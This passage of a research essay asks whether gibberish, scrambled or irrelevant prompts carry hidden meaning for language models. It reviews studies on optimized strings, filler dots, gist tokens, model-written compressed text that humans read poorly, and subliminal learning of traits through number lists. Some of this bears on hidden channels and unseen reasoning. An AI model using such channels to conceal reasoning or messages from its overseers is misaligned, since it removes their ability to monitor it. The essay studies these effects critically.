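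Mistral and Vicuna, the two models used in the search, kept 42% of their accuracy on the plain problems when given the scrambled versions, a smaller share than the other five models kept. If the strings were in a code particular to Mistral and Vicuna, those two should have done best on them. Llama-3-70B did best by a wide margin and was also the best at the plain problems, which suggests that general ability matters more than familiarity with a code.

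These percentages are rough, because with 100 problems chance alone can easily move a score by five points. The scores also depend on the prompt's format. In a second version of the test, the researchers presented the string first, had the model reply "OK, got it", and only then asked the question. Llama-3-8B's score on the shuffled facts rose from 0.29 to 0.51, although the words were just as scrambled, so some of its earlier errors evidently came from how it reacted to a strange-looking prompt. On the word problems, the average advantage of optimized strings over shuffled words shrank from 0.27 to 0.18 for models not used in the search.

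### What optimization adds to the words

Even so, every model did better with the optimized strings than with the shuffled words, on both datasets and in both formats. This is the most important result for the view that the strings are messages. The shuffled text contains every word of the original, while the optimized strings lack some of those words and include a lot of nonsense. The search must therefore have added something useful that other models can use.

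One candidate is word order. The search starts from a random order, but it can put a word in a new position if that makes the sentence easier to restore. The string for the EcoGardens fact includes, in this order, "EcoGardens", "sust" and "able", "nouvelles", "packstoff", "launched" and "initiative". "Nouvelles" is French for "new" and "Packstoff" is German for packing material, so the string has an equivalent for each of the six main words. They are close to their English order, except that "launched" comes too late and "sustainable" comes before "new". A random shuffle of six words would come at least this close about one time in seven, so a single example proves little. But anyone with the full set of strings could check whether the search tends to put words back in order.

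Parts of the strings may also work as a sort of instruction. The EcoGardens string continues with "deze sentence former", "grammar level" and "Parse Sie", which look like pieces of a request in Dutch, English and German to form or parse a sentence. All three example strings also contain "OK" near the end. These pieces are unrelated to gardens, gold or starfish, but they may encourage a model to treat the text around them as something to decode. If so, one part of the string carries content while another only conditions the output.

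An experiment could separate these effects by removing the debris from the optimized string, leaving the recognizable words in the same order, and testing how well models answer. A second test would add "Parse Sie" and similar fragments to the ordinary shuffled words. If word order and the fragments together accounted for the gap, a hidden code would not be needed to explain it.

The paper's additional baselines leave this question open. Duan and colleagues kept the 30%, 50% or 70% of the original tokens that influenced the model most and dropped the rest. Even with 70% of the tokens, Llama-3-70B solved only 24% of the word problems, against 75% with the optimized strings. But the 70% version of the starfish problem is "Carly collected7 starfish5 arms each and one seastar arms", which can't be solved because the number 14 is missing. The optimized string keeps all the numbers, so its advantage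 here may not come from anything unreadable.

### Models without instruction training

Chat models are trained on many sloppy requests, so Duan and colleagues also tried the word problems on base models. They put one or eight solved examples in plain English before each problem.

| Base model | Examples | Plain | Optimized | Share of plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 33% |
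| Mistral-7B | 8 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 48% |

Learning to predict text is apparently enough for a model to make some sense of these strings. Since the examples were in plain English, the models can't have learned a code from them. More examples still helped Mistral a lot with the optimized problems but barely helped with the plain ones, perhaps because they made it clearer that a solvable problem would follow. Duan and colleagues don't give base-model results for shuffled words, so it is unclear how much of the 38% and 42% the models would get from ordinary vocabulary alone.

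### Training on scrambled instructions

Duan and colleagues also used the strings as training data. They started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions with answers. GPT-4 shortened the instructions, and the search found an optimized version of each. They then fine-tuned three base models on the optimized instructions, leaving the answers in plain English, and compared them with models trained on the plain instructions.

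In AlpacaEval, where an AI judge chooses between two models' responses to ordinary requests, a win rate of 50% would mean a tie. The models trained on optimized instructions won 49.78% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B, for an average of 49.71%. (The main text of the paper gives 48.82%.)

This doesn't prove that the models understood the strings, because the tests were in plain English and a base model can learn a lot about following instructions from the answers alone. To check, the researchers trained other copies with either empty instructions or random tokens in place of instructions. The overall scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many established tests, were as follows.

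| Base model | Plain instructions | Optimized | Empty | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

Gemma scored only 0.023 lower when fine-tuned without instructions than with a thousand of them, so the tie between plain and optimized instructions is weak evidence about what the optimized strings contain. Instructions also matter little for Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where training with empty instructions gave the best score of the four conditions. Its lower scores come from questions that require a written answer.

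The main evidence comes from Llama-3-70B. Training with empty instructions lowered its score by 0.129, and the optimized strings recovered about nine tenths of that loss. The strings evidently carry enough information about each answer for training to work nearly as well as it does with English. Keywords alone might be enough for this, though. A model trained on random tokens learns that the user's text has no bearing on the answer, while one trained on instructions with a few relevant words learns to stay on the user's topic. The training experiments did not include shuffled instructions, which would be the obvious comparison.

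Duan and colleagues also trained models on optimized word problems and tested them on new optimized problems. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on plain problems and 14.5% after training with empty ones. So the strings share regularities that carry over to new strings. These regularities could be part of a code, or they could be by-products of the search, such as where it leaves the numbers and what kind of nonsense it puts around them. A model that learns to ignore the nonsense will do better on any string from the same search.

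### Picking out words and putting them in order

The researchers propose that a model filters out the noise, picks out the keywords and works out how they fit together once it receives the question. To test the first half of this explanation, they measured how far removing each token from the optimized word problems moved the final internal state of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing tokens that also occur in the plain version generally moved it more than removing the others. This fits the distinction between keyword and filler tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues drew for a different kind of optimized prompt.

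The evidence for reordering is weaker. Duan and colleagues compared the model's states for the optimized and plain versions of a problem as more of the question was added, and the states became much more alike when the question's relevant words appeared. But information in these models only flows forwards, so a later question can't change the states at the string's own tokens. The measurement must therefore include states at the question's tokens, which are the same in both prompts, so some convergence would occur even if the model had recovered none of the string's meaning. Testing the same question after a string for an unrelated problem would show how much.

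They also decoded states from the middle layers into words. In an optimized version of "Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500", the keywords appeared in the order "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives". The decoded text had those words in the same order with extra "a"s in between, and then "receives a salary". That phrase is in the right order, but a language model would predict "a salary" after "receives" in almost any text about pay. In another analysis, a parser trained on English sentences found a sensible structure in part of the EcoGardens string, but the parser always produces some structure, and the researchers picked out the sensible part themselves.

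Later work suggests that models are rather bad at explicitly reordering scrambled text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on scrambled versions of 3,543 fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with four characters and only one accepted order. Without step-by-step reasoning, the best model restored 31% and GPT-4o restored 23%, while choosing at random among the other orders would restore about 4%. The models often explained an expression's meaning correctly even when they failed to restore it. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62% but helped several other models only a little.

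A model that can explain a scrambled idiom without restoring it may also be able to answer a question about a scrambled sentence without restoring the sentence, because the question often shows how the words relate. For example, a model asked how many geckos Brandon sold the year before last hardly needs the original sentence if it has "86", "twice", "sold" and "geckos". This inference from idioms is limited, though, because a four-character idiom differs from a word problem, and a model might use a word order that it can't write out.

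### Restoring what isn't there

Successful reconstruction also depends on the model's existing knowledge. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) roughly reversed Duan and colleagues' method. They kept the grammar of English passages but replaced the content words with invented ones, so that a story might begin "At the ghybe of the swuint". They then asked models to translate the passages into normal English. Over 150 passages, GPT-5.1's translations averaged 0.59 in similarity to the originals, compared with 0.43 for a random passage of the same genre.

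In one extreme case, they replaced every content word in a passage about American law with "BLANK". The model still worked out that federal law overrides state law, and even that the state in the example was Massachusetts, though nothing in the text it received identified the state. It presumably recalled a well-known dispute that fitted the pattern. It also replaced the original's hearing aids with cigarettes, which suggests it was filling in the blanks with the most likely story. The best translation, with a similarity of 0.99, was of *Great Expectations*, which the model had seen in training.

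So when a model restores a sentence, some of the content may come from the model and not the string. Duan and colleagues guarded against this by inventing companies, so no model could recall their names or what they did. The protection is weaker for the word problems, where common sense can supply missing relations, such as the one between a starfish and its arms. In their own check, translation restored 56% of the invented facts and 66% of the word problems exactly, although the search had optimized every string for that.

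The two studies also differ in which models succeed. Lupyan and Yang found that base models couldn't translate their passages at all and that only models trained to reason did it well. In the other study, base models solved around 40% of the optimized word problems. A likely reason is that those strings keep most of their content words, so they are much easier to read than English without its content words.

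### Foreign language or damaged English

NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from the university where several of the researchers work, describes the strings as having "no recognizable words", though its own examples, the GoldMine and starfish strings, contain "stock", "last", "Inc.", "starfish" and "arms". It concludes that the language that models understand "isn't really ours at all". It also reports the 61.6% on word problems as the models' accuracy, when it is the share of their plain-text accuracy that they kept.

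Duan and colleagues' explanation doesn't support the idea of a foreign language either. They propose that the model filters out noise, finds the familiar words and infers how they belong together, which would make the scrambled strings damaged human language.

In the most directly relevant experiment, described in the paper's discussion of limitations, the researchers barred the search from using tokens of the original sentence and started it from a string without them. They call the results "significantly sub-optimal" but give no figures. They blame the search method and expect that a better optimizer could find strings that are both less natural and more effective.

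That may be true, since these searches do get stuck, and removing the helpful starting point by itself makes the problem harder. Some of the loss would also occur with a real foreign language. A French report about GoldMine Inc. would still contain "GoldMine" and "20%", because names and numbers have no translation. Barring those tokens would stop even a correct French sentence from working, so we should expect performance to drop on facts about invented companies.

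A fairer version would allow names and numbers but bar everything else that a person could recognize, including synonyms, misspellings and translations. Barring only the original tokens is too lenient because it allows words like "nouvelles" and "packstoff". If models not used in the search could still answer questions about what EcoGardens launched, the string would contain information that no human reader could find, and the case for models having their own code would be strong. Nobody appears to have published such a result or a direct reply to the paper.

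A language would also have to be consistent from one sentence to the next, and models can learn artificial codes that are consistent in this way. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, fine-tuned models on English text scrambled in various ways and measured how well the models then predicted it. Llama-3.2-3B predicted fully reversed text as well as normal text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 37% higher than normal on text shuffled by a fixed rule and 92% higher on text shuffled at random. The 92% figure is poor evidence about comprehension, because random order is unpredictable however well a model understands the words. Duan and colleagues ran a separate search for each sentence, and they don't report whether the same word tends to become the same gibberish in different strings. That would be easy to check, and without it we can't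 tell whether "unnatural language" is a language or only a collection of strings.

In a more recent study, *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models write the strange text themselves. They asked models to compress long documents as far as possible, whether or not people could read the result. The output, which they call BabelTele, mixes abbreviations, symbols, emojis and words from several human languages. Unlike the strings from Duan and colleagues, it is much shorter than the original. In the best reported case, text cut to 27.9% of its length kept 99.5% of its meaning by the study's measure. University students answered fewer questions correctly from BabelTele than from the original documents, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate.

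This is much closer to two-sided communication, since one model writes and another reads. Zhu and colleagues' instructions explicitly encouraged the models to mix languages and replace grammar with symbols, so the style is at least partly the researchers' idea, although they say the models produce such text spontaneously once readability no longer matters. The text is also made of human languages, symbols and abbreviations, so a reader who knew enough of them could presumably understand more of it than the students did.

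Models can also read compressed text that other models wrote, though how well they read it depended a good deal on which model had written it. On questions about long stories, Gemini answered 88.3% correctly from its own compressed text and 93.5% from GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's text may have kept more detail, since GPT-5.4 compressed less than Gemini did on another set of documents. Gemini answered only 77.1% correctly from text by Kimi, a Chinese model, and other models also had more trouble with Kimi's text.

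## Irrelevant and meaningless prompts that still change the output

Duan and colleagues' scrambled strings still contained most of the words a model needed. Other prompts improve a model's answers even though their words are unrelated to the task, or they contain no words at all. The model can't have decoded a task description from such a prompt, so these cases should best support the conditioning reading.

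### An instruction about soup stock

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, had models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote more than thirty templates for presenting the two sentences. Some templates asked the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that ...?", while others asked a wrong one, such as whether the text was sports news. Null templates put nothing between the sentences, and irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark there, for example that soup stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

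The models ranged from 235 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). Given a few worked examples, they learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with relevant ones, but did far worse with null templates. The success of irrelevant templates is less surprising because worked examples already show what the task is, and most of the models were also fine-tuned on them.

The results without examples are more informative. Most models barely beat guessing, but T0++, which its developers had trained on many written instructions though none for this task, scored 78% with a relevant question. It also scored 78% when the question was whether the second sentence was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed that instruction would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the question.

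T0++ did better on average with apt templates than with any other kind, so wording made some difference. But it could evidently do the task without being told to, and some of the necessary information probably came from the rest of the prompt. The soup template ends with the second sentence in quotation marks, followed by a question mark, and the researchers compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A person who had to answer that prompt with yes or no would probably guess the task too. Webson and Pavlick report that punctuation had a large effect in irrelevant templates, whereas apt instructions seemed to suppress that effect.

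These models were more sensitive to the meaning of the answer words than to the meaning of the instruction. When the smallest model had to learn to answer "no" for "yes" and "yes" for "no", its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower. A smaller version of T0++ learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a suitable question with "cat" and "dog".

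### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task, such as labeled texts, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks, and models generally still did better with randomly labeled examples than with none.

Other changes lowered scores more. In most settings, replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Texts without labels, or labels without texts, were generally no better than no examples. Examples with random labels therefore still show what kind of text is coming, which answers are possible and how to format them. They omit only which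 label goes with which text, and a model can often work that out without examples, such as by labelling a glowing review positive.

Random labels also differ from labels that are all wrong. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right, so together they follow no consistent rule. A model that ignored how texts and labels are paired should be equally unaffected when every label is wrong. This was nearly true of some models, but GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost almost ten points in classification. Min and colleagues also note that Kim and colleagues (2022) later found substantially lower accuracy with reversed labels. Models therefore do seem to pick up the pairing when it is consistent.

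### Searching for irrelevant prompts

More recent models also respond to prompts that seem irrelevant, according to *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's question. For each benchmark, they told Qwen3.5-27B to write 24 prompts that avoided the subject matter and any advice on getting answers right. A filter rejected prompts with forbidden words, such as "equation" for a maths test. The researchers scored the remaining prompts on training questions and had Qwen rewrite the best five into 24 new ones. After three rounds of rewriting, they compared the top prompts on separate validation questions and tested the winner on a third set.

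In one winning prompt for difficult science questions, the model is a sorter of tiles, only one of which fits the empty slot. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks in maths, science, medicine, general knowledge and solving murder mysteries. The general-purpose prompts are instructions to reason step by step or something similar, and PromptWizard is a program that optimizes a relevant prompt for each benchmark.

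| Model | Best of seven general-purpose prompts | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | One irrelevant prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

Each search considered about 96 prompts, and the best of 96 will look good on the questions used to choose it even if all 96 are equally good. But these scores come from questions the search never used, so luck in selection can't explain the gap on GSM8K, a large set of school maths problems. Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.0% there with the irrelevant prompt and 83.1% with either PromptWizard or the best general-purpose prompt. Some of the other tests are so small that chance alone can easily produce a gap of five points. The percentages suggest that GPQA,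 the science benchmark, had only 90 questions and the murder mysteries had 50.

Because a search selected these prompts, the result is limited as evidence about irrelevant prompts in general. Batorski and colleagues don't report the accuracy of random irrelevant prompts or of no system prompt. They show that a search can find an irrelevant-looking prompt that does about as well as standard ones, and better with the largest model. Webson and Pavlick fixed their templates before testing and compared whole categories, so their study is a better guide to what a typical irrelevant prompt does.

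### How irrelevant the prompts were

The filter removed words about the topic but left a good deal of information about how to answer. Four tiles of which only one fits resemble a multiple-choice question. In their breakdown of another prompt, about a librarian, the researchers note that its four catalogue cards stand for the four answer options. The prompt used for Qwen3.5-27B on all seven benchmarks explicitly tells the model to remove conversation, context and justification and to output only the option label or the value. It did as well as the seven tailored prompts.

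The researchers also searched for prompts that would steer a model towards particular answers without openly requesting them. Their printed example for prime numbers is a request for an ending that "cannot be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", close to a definition of a prime. Their example for always choosing option A is a description of a cave in which only the first breath leaves a cloud, followed by a request for the letter of the first breath. Prompts for option A made Qwen3.5-27B choose it about 99% of the time or more on three benchmarks, compared with around 90% for a direct order. These prompts seem to convey the instruction through metaphor rather than steer the model without content. With the prompts for prime numbers, only 15% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers were prime, compared with 66% for a direct order, and it is unclear how many would have been prime anyway.

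To check whether the prompts were relevant to the tasks, Batorski and colleagues compared vector representations of the prompts and the task descriptions. The selected prompts were about as dissimilar from the task descriptions as random text was. But this comparison probably measures mainly similarity of topic. A prompt about tiles has little in common with a description of a science exam, even if it conveys that the model should choose one option.

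The 256-token cap on responses may explain some of the gains. Requests for step-by-step reasoning make responses longer, and a response that hits the cap before giving its answer presumably counts as wrong. Many of the winning prompts ask for few words, so they may have helped the model finish within the cap without improving its reasoning. The paper doesn't report how many responses hit the cap. However, the cap can't easily explain every gain. On MATH500, a harder maths test, the winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B asks for a description of a scribe's quill and candle flame, yet accuracy was 46%, compared with 34% for the best general-purpose prompt.

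The prompts' poor transfer between benchmarks also has a simpler explanation than the one in the paper. The prompt that the search found for OLMo-3-7B on medical questions scored 14% on GSM8K, where OLMo's own GSM8K prompt scored 90%. The medical questions are multiple-choice, and a prompt that asks for an option letter will fail on problems whose answers are numbers. Batorski and colleagues instead infer that the prompts exploit idiosyncratic interactions between model and benchmark.

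The researchers also tested gibberish prompts, but only on GPQA. They told the generator to make 65% to 90% of each prompt nonsense. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, about the same as with a readable irrelevant prompt (54.4%) and well above the best general-purpose prompt (41.1%). The two smallest models scored 29%; guessing would give about 25%.

The nonsense may have contributed nothing to the change in output. One of the prompts includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "One char" and a request for the option letter. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to delete the nonsense and keep the English. When the goal was to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose A, gibberish reached 57% and readable prompts reached 99.7%. So for the most specific kind of steering, the readable words accounted for most of the effect.

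### Room to compute

A string can also help without conveying anything or giving evidence about what should come next. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with rows of dots between a question and its answer. Researchers call these dots filler tokens, but they differ from the easily replaced tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues call fillers.

The question was whether any three items in a list add up to zero, where each item $x_i$ is a short row of digits and the sums ignore everything but the last digit:

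$$\exists\, i,j,k \text{ distinct}:\quad x_i+x_j+x_k=\mathbf{0} \pmod{10}$$

When asked whether any three items in a list of twelve cancel out, a small transformer that had to answer at once got 66% right, little better than guessing. One that first read a row of dots got 100%. A transformer's layers limit how many steps it can take one after another, but each layer can do separate work at every token, even a meaningless dot. The transformer can add one pair of items at each dot, use the next layer to look for a third item that cancels the pair, and then check at the answer whether there was a match at any dot.

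The model had to learn to use the filler dots. It succeeded when half of its training data spelled out the sums of pairs, which can all be computed in parallel. When trained on dots alone, it stayed at about 71% accuracy. Training on worked solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. Pfau and colleagues report that earlier tests found no benefit from filler in GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

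Unlike earlier models, newer ones can benefit from filler tokens. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that counting before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition maths from 45% to 51% without written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains on small systems of equations, from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Neither model had special training for this. The choice of filler matters somewhat, since on one task scrambled counting or alphabet sequences did about ten points worse than orderly ones.

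A reader of the 2023 post *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* suggested, roughly, that filler may be just another odd prompt that happens to put a model in a better state. The reader argued that a fixed, meaningless string can't give a model any information about a particular task, and that weird input might simply make the model "look harder".

Two results from Brauer and colleagues count against this for the newer models. Filler before the question gave no benefit, although it looks just as odd there. The model's internal states at those dots can't contain any work on a question that comes later. They also copied the internal states at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different hidden value. This changed the answer in 35% of 409 pairs, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer, so the states evidently held information about the particular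 question.

The irrelevant system prompts can't work this way, because they come before the question. But the dots complicate the internal-state test from the opening section. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results, such as the two numbers in a sum, from the states at the dots, even though the dots themselves don't contain that information. So finding task content in the states at a string's tokens doesn't show that the string supplied it unless the experimenter rules out that it came from earlier text.

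### From effect to content

A string's effect on the output therefore doesn't show that the string has content for the model, even when the string is clearly meaningful. T0++ was given a meaningful question about grammar, but the question's meaning doesn't explain the model's answers.

These experiments don't show that effective strings in general lack content. In all of them, as in Duan and colleagues' training on empty instructions, the topic comes from somewhere else, usually the question. The system prompt about tiles doesn't have to convey any chemistry. But the gibberish about stars comes with no question, so whatever makes Vicuna write about star formation has to come from the string. The scrambled word problems likewise had to supply the numbers, and an irrelevant prompt couldn't supply either the numbers or the topic.

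Defenders of the message reading can also reply that these prompts are irrelevant only to the subject of the questions, and may still convey a style or register instead of a task. This fits much of the evidence. Batorski and colleagues' prompts are mostly requests for brief, final, unexplained answers, and examples with random labels still show the kind of text and the form of the answer.

Any effect can be called a style after the fact, so the reply is empty unless someone states the supposed style in plain words and checks whether that works as well. If "answer in a few words and end with the option letter" gave Qwen3.5-27B the same accuracy as the tiles, that would be good evidence for the reply. Hewitt and colleagues did something similar when they replaced their invented words with the model's own descriptions of them. The reply looks less promising for the remark about Middle English,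 because it is hard to name a style that would lead a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

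## How much a prompt can carry: trained vectors, short keys and number strings

The gibberish about stars has to supply at least a topic, because nothing else in the prompt does. People who call such strings compressed also claim that the string holds more information than plain language of the same length. Counting bits is a simple way to check this.

### Counting bits

A token from a vocabulary of $V$ entries carries at most $\log_2 V$ bits, so $n$ tokens carry at most $n\log_2 V$. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, or 15.6 bits per token, so the ten-token prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues optimized can hold up to 156 bits. The continuations average 8.4 tokens, and listing the token numbers of a typical one takes about 131 bits, slightly less than the prompt can hold. Pruning shortens the average prompt to about eight tokens, or 126 bits, which is roughly the same size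 as the continuation.

Evil twins aren't shorter than their originals either. In the five main examples from Melamed and colleagues, the originals total 245 characters and the twins about 250. The scrambled strings from Duan and colleagues are much longer than the text they stand for. The starfish sentence, for example, grows from 73 characters to nearly 200.

These searches weren't designed to shorten anything, so they were unlikely to find a compact code even if one exists. But the strings they found are not compact codes. Researchers do achieve real compression when they replace words with trained numbers.

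### Gist tokens

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, trained two models, LLaMA-7B and Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, to compress an instruction into a single new token. They put this gist token after the instruction and blocked later tokens from using anything before it, so all information about the instruction had to pass through the gist token. Ordinary training on instructions and answers then taught each model both to encode the instruction in the gist token and to use it.

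The hardest test used instructions written by people, which averaged 26 tokens. ChatGPT compared the answers with those of a model given the whole instruction, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. LLaMA-7B won 45.8% of the time with a gist, and 22.2% when trained without any instructions. Mu and colleagues also replaced each instruction with a single ordinary token from its most distinctive word, such as "salary" for a request to write to one's boss about a raise. That version won 24.6% of the time.

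A gist token evidently carries far more information than an ordinary token can. Its vocabulary entry is the same every time, and the content is in the activations the model computes at that position, about 260,000 numbers in LLaMA-7B. Twenty-six ordinary tokens hold at most 390 bits. Gisting therefore shortens the prompt, which saves computing time, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits.

A gist is much closer to a message in the model's own code than a gibberish prompt is. The same training shaped how the model writes gists and how it reads them, as in Lewis's signalling systems, and the model can write gists for instructions it has never seen. But researchers had to teach it this code, so gisting is no evidence that an ordinary model already has one. Some of the content of such representations can also be put into words. *Say More with Less* (2024) describes a method that turns them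 into short text prompts, and these prompts improved the accuracy of other models such as Llama-7B.

### A text stored in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, left the model itself unchanged. For each text $t_1,\dots,t_N$ they trained one input vector $m$, placed before the text, to minimize

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i\mid m,\,t_{<i})$$

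They then looked for the longest texts in which the model still predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. They also measured how many fewer bits the model needed to encode a text with the vector than without it.

| Model | Longest book text (tokens) | Longest list of random words (tokens) | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
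| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

At 99% accuracy, up to 15 of the 1,568 tokens can be wrong. The test also supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones, as it might when a model writes freely. Each text also needed its own round of training.

Still, the vector does supply the text. The models reproduced fan fiction published after their release as well as they reproduced old books, so they weren't relying on memorized text. On the Llama models, the vector supplied about as many bits for random words as for books. It could store more tokens of book text because the model can predict much of ordinary English by itself. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could in theory hold 65,536 bits, and Llama-3.1-8B used roughly 7% of that.

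Dividing bits by tokens in these figures gives a stricter bit count, about 3 bits per token of book text for Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 for Pythia-1.4B. An ordinary token can carry about 16 bits, so an ideal code made of ordinary tokens could shorten such text by a factor of three to five. At 5 bits per token, an 8.4-token continuation would need a prompt of only three tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues used ten and found that fewer were usually not enough. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because their continuations came from a larger Pythia model and a different kind of text.

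The vectors show how much information can go into a model through its input. By themselves, they don't favour the view that nonsensical prompts are messages, because a vector only has to make the right tokens probable for the model to reproduce a text.

### Reading a vector by its nearest words

An obvious way to interpret a trained vector is to find the vocabulary token whose own vector is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this can be badly misleading. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with an extra term that kept the vectors close to a text of their choice:

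$$\ell'(p)=\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E(q)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the loss on the task, $E(q)$ contains the vectors of the chosen text $q$, $L$ is the length of the prompt, and $\gamma$ controls how close the prompt must stay to the text. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words overlapped 98% with the unrelated text. Across the five tasks, the overlap averaged 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was under 2%. A soft prompt can thus get a model to classify reviews correctly even when the prompt's nearest words form an instruction to do something else. This was harder with very short prompts and easier with larger models.

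Khashabi and colleagues started the training at the chosen text and penalized any move away from it, so the nearest words of an ordinary soft prompt may be less misleading. They showed that the small differences between the vectors and the nearest tokens can hold everything a task requires. A gibberish string has no such differences, because it consists of exact tokens. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution in interpreting vectors, but it gives little reason to think that the recognizable words in gibberish prompts are irrelevant.

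### Keys to memorized text

Some short strings of ordinary tokens do produce much longer passages. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, searched for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes a model output a text $y$ exactly, and computed

$$\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where the bars count tokens. The search starts with five random tokens. It tries one token fewer after each success and five more after each failure, so, unlike the searches for evil twins, it actively looks for short prompts.

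In one example, the researchers asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and added "Iron imper". The model replied with a 16-word saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty". The two added tokens hold at most 30 bits, enough to pick one item out of a billion but too few to spell out a saying the model didn't already know. The token "imper" also clearly hints at the saying's first word.

Such a string is a key, meaning that it releases information already in the model's weights, whereas a message gives its receiver new information. A key can therefore be very short, no matter how long the text it releases is.

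The compression results fit this account. On Pythia-1.4B, Schwarzschild and colleagues found prompts shorter than the text they produced for almost half of a set of famous quotes and for some Wikipedia sentences from the model's training data, mainly ones that occur many times on the internet. They found none for news sentences published after the training data was collected, or for 100 random strings of tokens.

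The search for shorter prompts was almost certain to fail on the random strings. There are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as nine-token strings, and each prompt yields only one output, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. The news sentences are more informative because they can be compressed. At 5 bits per token, an ideal code could convey a 20-token sentence in seven tokens. Yet the search never found a prompt shorter than the sentence itself, even though the same model can reproduce 160 tokens of a book from one trained vector.

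This is the most direct evidence against a compressed language made of ordinary tokens, but it isn't conclusive. The search may miss short prompts. It also required the exact wording, and a code that conveyed only the gist of a sentence could be shorter.

A prompt can be both a key and a message. A plain request for the first line of a famous novel is a message, and it also retrieves stored text. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention a prompt that asks a model to count from 1 to 1,000, which produces a very long answer that the model need not have memorized. The length of an output is thus a poor guide to how much information its prompt contains. The gibberish about stars, for instance, only has to select a topic, because the astronomy comes from Vicuna's weights.

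### Numbers that pass on a trait

Most of the strings discussed so far contain recognizable pieces of human language, so lists of numbers seem a better place to look for a private code. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through such lists, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any response that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before, although it was never given the instruction.

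This is an effect of training, not prompting. The numbers change the student's weights and are absent when the student answers the question, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can read "cats" in a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues report that language models can't work out the animal by inspecting the data.

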